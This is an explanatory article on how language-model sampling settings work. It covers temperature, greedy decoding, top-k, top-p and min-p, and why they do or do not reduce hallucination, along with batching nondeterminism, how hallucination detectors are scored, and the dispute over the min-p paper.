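# Temperature, sampling settings and hallucination in language models, and how to detect output that has gone off track

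## How a language model picks words, and what counts as hallucination or drift

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by running a model repeatedly, adding one word each time. A separate step, called decoding, uses the probabilities to pick each word, and developers can change its settings. The best known setting is temperature, which controls how often less likely words are picked.

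Lowering the temperature can help when a chatbot makes things up if the invented answer was a less likely one picked by chance, but it makes an invented answer more likely to appear if that answer already has the highest probability.

### From text to probabilities and back again

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to a word, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, shows the German word "Trägheit" (inertia) split into three.

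For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any number, negative ones included, so they cannot serve as probabilities as they stand. The softmax formula converts them:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every result comes out above zero, and together they add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words:

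| Next word | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. "All" has a logit 0.3 higher than "the", so it is exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as likely, and adding 10 to every logit would change nothing. Because the exponential is never zero, softmax gives each of the many thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary some chance of coming next, even those that make no sense in context.

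Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The software first combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any earlier conversation, and the question into one prompt. It cuts this text into tokens and swaps each token for a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The neural network processes those lists and produces a probability for every possible next token. "Charles" should get a high probability, and perhaps so should "The", as the start of a longer sentence. The decoding step picks a token, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the network runs again. If it picked "Charles", "Darwin" becomes very likely. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

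The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, so the same model and text give the same output every time. Random sampling instead draws a token in proportion to its probability. In the toy case, it would pick "all" about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times.

The model doesn't look anything up or check facts during this loop unless a developer has added a tool for it. Its probabilities come from training, mainly from pretraining, in which the network is trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A true answer tends to be likely when the training text contained it often. Each picked token becomes part of the input, so a wrong one affects everything after it. For example, if the model picks the wrong first name, it then picks a surname that fits that name.

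### What counts as hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know".

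Kalai and colleagues call such answers "confident, plausible falsehoods". Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also include content that contradicts itself and content with no reliable grounding. A workable broad definition of a hallucination is content stated as fact that is false, or that the source given to the model does not support. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that what counts depends on the task and on what the output should cover. An invented animal in a bedtime story, for example, is not a hallucination, because it is not stated as fact.

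The plainest kind is a false statement about the world, such as a wrong birthday for a real person. Catching it takes outside knowledge.

A different kind of hallucination occurs when the model is working from a document and its output departs from it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. Researchers usually call a contradiction like this intrinsic. The output can also add something the document never mentioned, which many researchers call extrinsic. For example, a summary of an article about Paris might add that the city has Europe's largest rainforest. Contradictions are often easier to catch, since the evidence against them is in the document. Checking an addition may require outside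 research, and even if the addition is true, it is still a fault in the summary because readers will assume the article reported it.

Fabrication means supplying details of something that does not exist or is not in the source. PGGB is one example. Another comes from *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in which a model is asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and describes its unique collections of novels. Fabrication overlaps with the other kinds, since a description of an imaginary shop is also false. It is a separate category because the model has no better details to give, so it should abstain, meaning decline to answer or say it does not know.

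Researchers disagree about whether every false statement should count as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the prompt, and treat factual error as a separate problem. If a model's training data ends in September 2023, its answer that the most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games. They do not count this as a hallucination because it matches the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and asks where the document places them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games were in Paris.

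This distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A model with stale knowledge needs newer information, whereas abstaining can stop a model from inventing things without it having to learn anything new. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and they have to make up nonexistent things when they need a subject that no model has seen. Other researchers still use "hallucination" more broadly. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, measured against the world, and faithfulness errors, measured against the input and instructions. The broader usage seems more natural for a user who wants to know when the last Olympics were.

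The choice of definition affects measured hallucination rates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across benchmarks partly compares definitions rather than methods. If one model has a hallucination rate of 5% on one test and another has a rate of 20% on a different test, those figures may reveal very little about which model to trust.

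### Wrong by chance, and wrong every time

A language model can get a fact wrong because sampling happened to pick an unlikely word, even though the model gave the correct word a higher probability. Sampling again will usually fix this kind of error. If the model learned the fact wrong and gives the wrong word most of the probability, sampling again will usually repeat the error.

A language model makes a chance error when it ranks the right answer first but the random draw lands on a different one. Another try will probably come out right. It makes a consistent error when it ranks a wrong answer first, so it repeats the error when the user asks again. Sampling settings can reduce chance errors, but they don't correct consistent ones.

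In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common the stubborn errors are by putting trivia and science questions to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside the network). They recorded each model's greedy answer and, whenever it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They labelled the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

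Every error in the study was already in the greedy answer, so switching from sampling to greedy decoding would have removed none of them, including the ones labelled inconsistent. An error counted as "self-consistent" only if the same wrong answer came back all 15 times, so 14 out of 15 was not enough. The models are also fairly small by the standards of late 2026. The trend may or may not continue in much larger ones, but it gives little reason to expect that scale alone will get rid of consistent errors.

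Many invented answers don't fit either description neatly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Most likely, the probability was spread thinly over many plausible titles. Greedy decoding would not fix this, because it would repeat one of the wrong titles every time. The answer would look more reliable but still be wrong.

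Kalai and colleagues have a theory of where to expect such gaps. A model can learn spelling from its regularities, but no pattern links a person to a birthday, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, they prove that a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The proof requires the model's probabilities to be approximately calibrated, meaning that they match how often things are true, and later training can change that. It also assumes error-free training data, so errors in the data cannot be the whole explanation for hallucination.

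### Out of scope, and drift

Developers usually set up a deployed system to handle a particular subject or task, and a request or an answer is out of scope when it falls outside that subject or task. Whether an answer is in scope doesn't depend on whether it is true. For example, if a bank's assistant is set up to handle accounts and cards, and it correctly tells a customer how long to boil an egg, the answer is true but out of scope.

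An answer can also be false while staying on topic. An Air Canada support chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the company to pay damages. A filter that only checked whether the conversation was about air travel would have missed the error.

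Drift is the gradual departure of a text, a conversation or an agent from the facts, subject or goal it started with. (An agent is a model that can act by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar.) Researchers use the word loosely. *Large Language Models Hallucination* applies it to any output that "drifts from the original input or context", sudden or not. Gradual drift is harder to notice. Suppose a user asks for a history of the bicycle, and the text gets to the pneumatic tyre, moves on to rubber, and finishes with a page about plantations in Malaya. Each paragraph follows sensibly from the one before, and every sentence may be true, so a reader would have to compare the text with the original request to notice the drift.

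A language model can easily drift off topic because it picks each new token based on all the text so far, including its own output. A small departure from the subject therefore influences what comes next. Factual errors can carry forward in the same way, so a wrong date in the second paragraph can lead to a wrong sequence of events in the fifth.

### How to score a detector

Much of the work on hallucination and drift goes into detectors, programs that try to flag bad output or unsuitable requests. A detector typically gives each case a score and flags cases that score above a threshold its operator chooses. The detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also produces more false alarms.

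How far to trust a flag depends on how common bad cases are, as well as on the detector's detection rate and false alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are invented, and a detector catches 80% of the invented answers but also flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 80 invented answers and 90 good ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were invented, it would flag 8 invented answers and 99 good ones.

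Researchers often use AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two invented answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good answers score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The invented answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one invented and one good answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

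A single AUROC can obscure which errors a detector catches. Tan and colleagues tested a method that asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the method reached an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for self-consistent errors. It does poorly on self-consistent errors because the model repeats the same wrong answer every time, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

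## Temperature: what it changes and what it cannot

Temperature is a number, T, that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the decoding step draws a token. The software divides every logit by T and then applies softmax as usual:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, written as uᵢ in the earlier softmax formula. At T = 1 the division leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes likely tokens more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and makes unlikely tokens more likely. In the four-word example, "all" had a logit 0.3 above that of "the", which made it 1.35 times as likely as "the". At T = 0.5 the gap doubles to 0.6, and "all" becomes 1.82 times as likely.

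A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case. Mistral AI's documentation page *Temperature* explains that a setting of zero usually switches the model to greedy decoding. This agrees with the formula, because the top token's probability approaches 1 as T nears 0, unless two tokens tie for the top.

### Why the ranking never changes

Write qᵢ for the model's own probability for token i, the one it has at T = 1. Then qᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the whole vocabulary, and so exp(zᵢ) = S·qᵢ. Since exp(zᵢ/T) is the same as exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, the temperature formula becomes

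pᵢ = (S·qᵢ)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (S·qⱼ)^(1/T) = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T)

The factor S^(1/T) appears in the top and in every term of the bottom, so it cancels. Temperature therefore raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Before rescaling, T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and T = 2 takes their square roots.

Suppose token i starts out more probable than token j, so that qᵢ > qⱼ. Raising two positive numbers to the same positive power preserves their order, so qᵢ^(1/T) > qⱼ^(1/T) for every T above 0. The formula then divides both by the same sum, which also preserves their order, so pᵢ > pⱼ. Temperature therefore cannot change how tokens rank, and greedy decoding picks the token that ranked first before temperature was applied.

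Zenn and Geiping (2026) point out in *When are likely answers right?* that a low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but leaves them possible. Ruling them out takes a cutoff such as top-p. More generally, according to a textbook-style account in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), temperature "does not change what the model knows".

### Two models and the capital of Australia

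Suppose someone asks two models for the capital of Australia, and each city's name is a single token. Model A gives Canberra, the right answer, a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05. Model B has learned the fact incorrectly and gives Sydney 0.55, Canberra 0.40 and Melbourne 0.05.

At T = 0.5 the formula squares these numbers. Model A's become 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.665, so Canberra's new probability is 0.64/0.665, or 96.2%. Model B's squares are 0.3025 for Sydney, 0.16 for Canberra and 0.0025 for Melbourne. They add up to 0.465, so Canberra falls to 0.16/0.465, or 34.4%. The same steps give the error rates at other temperatures:

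| | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, wrong answers | 40.6% | 20% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Model B, wrong answers | 60.4% | 60% | 65.6% | 100% |

Cooling removes chance errors, like model A's, and fixes consistent errors, like model B's, in place.

Raising the temperature doesn't fix model B either. Sydney remains more likely than Canberra at every temperature, so Canberra can never reach 50%. Model B's error rate is lowest, at about 59.7%, when T is roughly 1.3. Beyond that, Melbourne gains more than Canberra does, and at very high temperatures both models pick one of the three cities at random.

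Mistral AI's documentation recommends very low temperatures for mathematics, classification and healthcare because these need accurate answers. This advice suits a model like A but not one like B, and a real model is usually like A on some questions and like B on others. If a model is like A on 70 questions and like B on another 30, it gets on average 32 of the 100 wrong at T = 1, 22 wrong at T = 0.5 and 30 wrong at T = 0. The totals at T = 1 and T = 0 are nearly the same, but at T = 1 the errors are scattered over all 100 questions and change from one run to the next, while at T = 0 they are the same 30 every time. How a real model's error rate changes with temperature has to be measured, since it depends on how many questions of each kind there are and how close the competing answers are in probability.

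The three-city example also understates the effect of high temperatures, because a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share the other 0.1 equally, with 0.000002 each. At T = 1, the model picks nonsense one time in ten. At T = 2, we take the square root of each probability and then rescale. The right token's 0.9 becomes 0.95, but each 0.000002 becomes about 0.0014, and 50,000 of those add up to about 71. After rescaling, the right token has a probability of only 1.3%. Real probabilities aren't spread this evenly, so the right token's probability usually falls more gradually as temperature rises.

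### Sharpening each word is not sharpening the whole answer

The ranking argument applies to only one token at a time, but most answers contain many tokens. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable answer.

Suppose a model has to name the author of *Frankenstein*, and each name takes two tokens. It gives "Mary Shelley" a probability of 0.45, "John Polidori" 0.30 and "John Keats" 0.25, so the right answer is the most probable. But decoding selects the first name before the surname, and "John" has a probability of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, against 0.45 for "Mary". Greedy decoding therefore picks "John", then "Polidori", and gives the wrong author every time.

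Milder cooling also makes "Mary" less likely. At T = 0.5 the squares of 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.2025 and 0.3025, so after rescaling "Mary" drops from 45% to 40%. If the software could square the probabilities of the three whole answers instead, "Mary Shelley" would rise to 57%. The results differ because temperature squares the total probability of everything that could follow "John", while the other method would square the smaller probability of each "John" answer separately, which reduces their combined share.

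Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a similar two-token example to correct the belief that low-temperature sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up with the same main title, note that cooling each token and sharpening whole answers can give arbitrarily different results even with two tokens. In the *Frankenstein* case, as T approaches 0, cooling each token makes "John Polidori" nearly certain, while sharpening whole answers by the same power makes "Mary Shelley" nearly certain.

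When an answer has several tokens, lowering the temperature removes chance errors only if the correct next token is the most probable one at every step. If it isn't, a low temperature can turn an occasional error into one that occurs on every run.

A greedy choice can also go wrong in the middle of an answer. The *Beam Search* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example where the greedy sequence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Choosing the second most likely token at the second step changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and the new sequence has a higher probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054.

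Finding the most probable answer for certain would mean checking every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers ten tokens long. Beam search instead keeps several partial answers at each step and drops the rest. A wider beam, which keeps more partial answers, does not always give better results. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found that wider beams often led to sequences that open with very improbable tokens and continue with probable ones. Those sequences tended to get lower evaluation scores.

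More recent results are mixed. Karan and Du built a slower sampler that approximates the sharpening of whole answers, and it nearly matched models further trained with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and science questions. Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, and none reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable answers, but not reliably more correct ones. Among repeated answers to a single question, the more probable ones were no more likely to be right on average, except on a set of maths problems. This gives some reason to look for more probable answers in maths, but the case looks weak for other kinds of question. Even a perfect search would find only the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, which may not be correct.

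### Why temperature 0 still gives varying output

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. On real servers it often doesn't.

Part of the reason is that computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a program added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different results.

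A language model computes its logits from a very large number of such sums. The rounding differences are tiny and don't affect the output when one token is far ahead, as Canberra is in model A. When two tokens are almost tied, though, a rounding difference can swap their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and the rest of the text can change as a result.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation of the main reason the order of addition changes between two identical requests. According to that explanation, the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models do thousands of calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. But the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. They also note that an ordinary run of a language model doesn't normally use the operations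 whose order depends on which calculation finishes first.

They blame batching instead. To save time, a server processes requests from several users in one batch. The GPU routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, because the fastest way for a few requests is not the fastest for many. If a user sends the same prompt twice, the numbers may therefore be added in a different order the second time because the server was busier. The difference comes from the size of the batch, not the content of other users' requests.

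The post measures the effect on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through the sentence about Feynman's birth, at "May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

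Their fix is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations in the network need this change, and the hardest is attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces under a different load. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256, which leaves a last piece of 232. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

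The fix slows generation. For 1,000 short replies from a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the approach. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they reduced the slowdown to about 34%. The slowdown can also affect users who didn't ask for repeatable output. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required it forced the whole batch through the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%.

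Besides batch size, a server may also vary whether it cuts a long prompt into chunks or reuses work saved from an earlier request with the same opening. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, by checking whether the logits matched to the last bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, most of these modes passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, all of them failed some comparisons in every category, including batch size. A mismatch in the last bit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these failures don't mean that users would often see different text. Qin and colleagues also built their own server, which passed all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than the standard modes.

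For most users, a temperature of 0 makes output much more repeatable but doesn't guarantee identical results. Some services also let developers set a seed, the starting number for the random number generator, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random draws, not rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size or the number or type of GPUs could change a model's greedy output. These differences can matter in practice, especially for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A small rounding difference near the start could change the working that follows and affect accuracy.

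### Repeatable and wrong

Repeatable output is useful for finding bugs, auditing and comparing experiments, but it isn't evidence that an answer is right. If model B ran on a server with the new kernels, it would output "Sydney" a thousand times out of a thousand. Variation isn't evidence of error either. Both continuations about Feynman were true, because he was born in Queens, which is part of New York City.

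*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 240 small arithmetic problems, such as finding d when a = 3, b = 2, c = a + b and d = c + 1. The model got 11.7% of them right under greedy decoding and 12.1% at T = 1. It always replied with a bare number, as the prompt asked, so its failures were wrong sums rather than badly formatted answers. The model is small and old by current standards, and much better ones exist, but its errors under greedy decoding were not caused by random sampling.

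Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), engineers at the heating and cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies, reached a similar view from practice. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, they compare ways to make a model's maintenance plans and fault reports more dependable, and they don't include temperature among them. They accept that a lower temperature makes repeated runs more alike, but say it can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations inside the model.

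*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that variability is central to how these models work and that deterministic output does harm. That seems too strong for an auditor who needs to reproduce a result, but a single fixed answer can hide signs of an error. Model B always answers "Sydney" at T = 0 but answers "Canberra" four times in ten at T = 1, so a user who asks several times at T = 1 will probably notice that something is wrong.

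## Top-k, top-p and min-p: cutting off unlikely words

Truncation sampling sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero at each step, then draws from the rest. A low temperature only makes those tokens rarer.

### Why tiny probabilities matter

A single nonsense token may have a one-in-a-million chance of coming next, but a vocabulary holds many thousands of such tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called them the "unreliable tail" and argued that models give them too much probability in total. In their tests, text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, was hard to follow. One passage about stranded whales reported a migration of "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird that the model had made up.

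The risk grows with the length of the text. Suppose the bad tokens together have a 0.1% chance at each step, and the draws are independent. The chance of drawing at least one in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Over 2,000 tokens, it rises to about 86%.

In real text the risk varies from step to step, and one bad token can lead to more. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between. Human writing had a perplexity of 12.4 under GPT-2, while text sampled from the full distribution had 22.7. Greedy decoding avoids the tail, but it made GPT-2 repeat itself in loops. Truncation removes the tail but keeps some randomness among the likelier tokens.

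### How each rule chooses what to keep

Top-k, top-p and min-p differ only in how they choose which tokens to keep. In all three, the software sorts the tokens by probability and keeps a pool of the most likely ones. It then divides each probability in the pool by the pool's total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, and draws a token.

Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens at every step, so k = 40 keeps the 40 most probable. Holtzman and colleagues point out that no single k suits every context. Hundreds of words could reasonably follow "She opened the door and saw a", and k = 40 discards most of them. Only a few could reasonably follow "The Eiffel Tower is in", so most of the 40 are bad candidates, and the rescaling makes each of them slightly more likely.

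Their alternative, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the software adds tokens from the top of the list until their combined probability reaches 0.9. The pool shrinks when one token dominates and grows when many are plausible. (Some later methods also shrink p as a sentence goes on.) On a measure that combines human ratings with statistics about the text, top-p at 0.95 scored 0.97, against 0.67 for sampling from the full distribution. Top-k scored 0.19 with k = 40 but came close to top-p with k = 640, scoring 0.94.

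Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced min-p, which sets the cut-off as a fraction of the top token's probability. The software finds the highest probability, p_max, multiplies it by a chosen setting b, and keeps every token that satisfies

pᵢ ≥ b × p_max

With b = 0.1, a token stays if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend settings between 0.05 and 0.1. They also warn that a min-p of 0.1 isn't equivalent to a top-p of 0.9. If the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, while min-p at 0.1 has a cut-off of 8% and keeps only the first.

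*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why cut-offs like these help. It proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a true probability above zero, meaning that it could really come next in the language the model is imitating. This doesn't guarantee that the resulting statement is factually correct. For example, "Sydney" can pass as the capital of Australia because people do sometimes write that it is.

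### The two models again

Model A gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05. Top-p at 0.9 keeps both Canberra and Sydney, because Canberra alone falls short of 0.9 and the two together reach 0.95. It removes Melbourne, which raises Canberra's probability to 0.80/0.95, or 84.2%. Min-p at 0.2 sets a cut-off of 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16. Sydney is just below that, so only Canberra remains.

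Model B gives Sydney 0.55, Canberra 0.40 and Melbourne 0.05. Top-p again needs two cities to reach 0.9. Min-p's cut-off is now 0.11, which is below Canberra's 0.40, so both rules keep Sydney and Canberra.

| | Model A keeps | Model A, wrong answers | Model B keeps | Model B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all three | 20% | all three | 60% |
| Top-p 0.9 | Canberra, Sydney | 15.8% | Sydney, Canberra | 57.9% |
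| Min-p 0.2 | Canberra | 0% | Sydney, Canberra | 57.9% |

Min-p's perfect score on model A depends on the setting. At 0.1, which is within the recommended range, the cut-off is 0.08, so min-p keeps Sydney and gives the same result as top-p.

Removing Melbourne improves model B by two percentage points, but truncation can't do much more for it. These rules cut from the bottom of the list and always keep the top token, so they cannot remove a wrong answer that ranks first. Stricter settings make model B's results worse. Min-p at 0.8 gives a cut-off of 0.44, which removes Canberra and leaves "Sydney" as the only possible answer. Top-k with k = 1 does the same because it is equivalent to greedy decoding.

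### Temperature first or truncation first

Most software lets developers set a temperature and a truncation rule together. The order of the two steps can matter a great deal with top-p and min-p, but it makes no difference with top-k. Temperature doesn't change how tokens rank, so the same k tokens are kept either way and end up with the same probabilities.

At T = 2, model A's probabilities flatten to 59.4% for Canberra, 25.7% for Sydney and 14.9% for Melbourne. If the software applies temperature first, min-p at 0.2 has a cut-off of 11.9%, so all three cities stay and the model is wrong 40.6% of the time. If the software truncates first, only Canberra remains, whatever the temperature, so the model is never wrong. For top-p at 0.9, the error rate is 40.6% with temperature first and 30.2% with truncation first.

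For min-p the effect has a simple formula. Write qᵢ for a token's probability before temperature and q_max for the highest one. Temperature turns the ratio qᵢ/q_max into (qᵢ/q_max)^(1/T), so with temperature first a token stays if

(qᵢ/q_max)^(1/T) ≥ b, which is the same as qᵢ/q_max ≥ b^T

At T = 2, a min-p setting of 0.2 therefore acts like a setting of 0.04 on the original probabilities. At T = 3, a setting of 0.1 acts like 0.001. A high temperature loosens the filter while also making unlikely words more probable, and a temperature below 1 tightens it.

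Top-p can loosen even more. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The word "light" has a probability of 98.3% at T = 1, but only 34.4% at T = 3. Top-p therefore keeps a long list of words to reach its total, including "water" and "moisture", and "light" ends up with 38.2%. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", and gives "light" 80.9%. If truncation had come before temperature, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at its recommended settings would both have kept only "light".

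Open-source developers and commercial providers more commonly apply temperature before cutting off unlikely words, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Still, a developer who copies settings from one program to another should check the order, because the same numbers can produce quite different text if it changes.

### The dispute over min-p

ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the min-p paper for an oral presentation. The paper's review scores ranked 18th among all submissions. Its main claim was that min-p gives better and more varied text than other rules, especially at high temperatures.

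Part of the evidence came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, top-p was slightly ahead at T = 0.7, with 36.1% of answers right against 35.2% for min-p. Min-p led 30.9% to 27.7% at T = 1, and 18.4% to 0.7% at T = 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate short stories for quality and diversity. They concluded from 54 valid responses that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p.

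Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the ratings for plain sampling (with no truncation), a third of all those collected. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 statistical tests comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p, on quality and on diversity, at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 at the usual 5% level. But running many tests makes a false positive more likely, and after a standard correction for this, only one result remained significant.

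Nguyen and colleagues had instead pooled all their settings into one test. Some settings used a top-p of 0.1, which is so strict that the three stories in each set came out nearly alike. Readers rated these sets about 2 out of 10 for diversity, which lowered top-p's average.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a much larger test on GSM8K, using about 6,000 hours of GPU time. They took nine small models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and tried four samplers at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They compared the best score each sampler reached when all had the same number of settings to try. Schaeffer (2025) reports in the blog version of *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did best for the other three. The min-p authors objected that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models.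 A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did best for two Gemma 2 models from Google.

Nguyen and colleagues corrected their paper in response to some of the criticism. In a comparison judged by an AI model, they had reported the higher of two scores for min-p but the lower of two for top-p. The revised paper gives top-p's higher score, though the difference between the two top-p scores was much smaller than the margin of error. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because their search had returned many false positives.

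Their main reply was a second study with human readers. They said the first study's software, Hugging Face's Transformers library, applied temperature after truncation, which hid the differences between samplers. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they say the library applies temperature first. They also said readers had overlooked incoherent writing, and quoted a garbled passage that got 7 or 8 out of 10. If they are right, the first study is weak evidence for either side.

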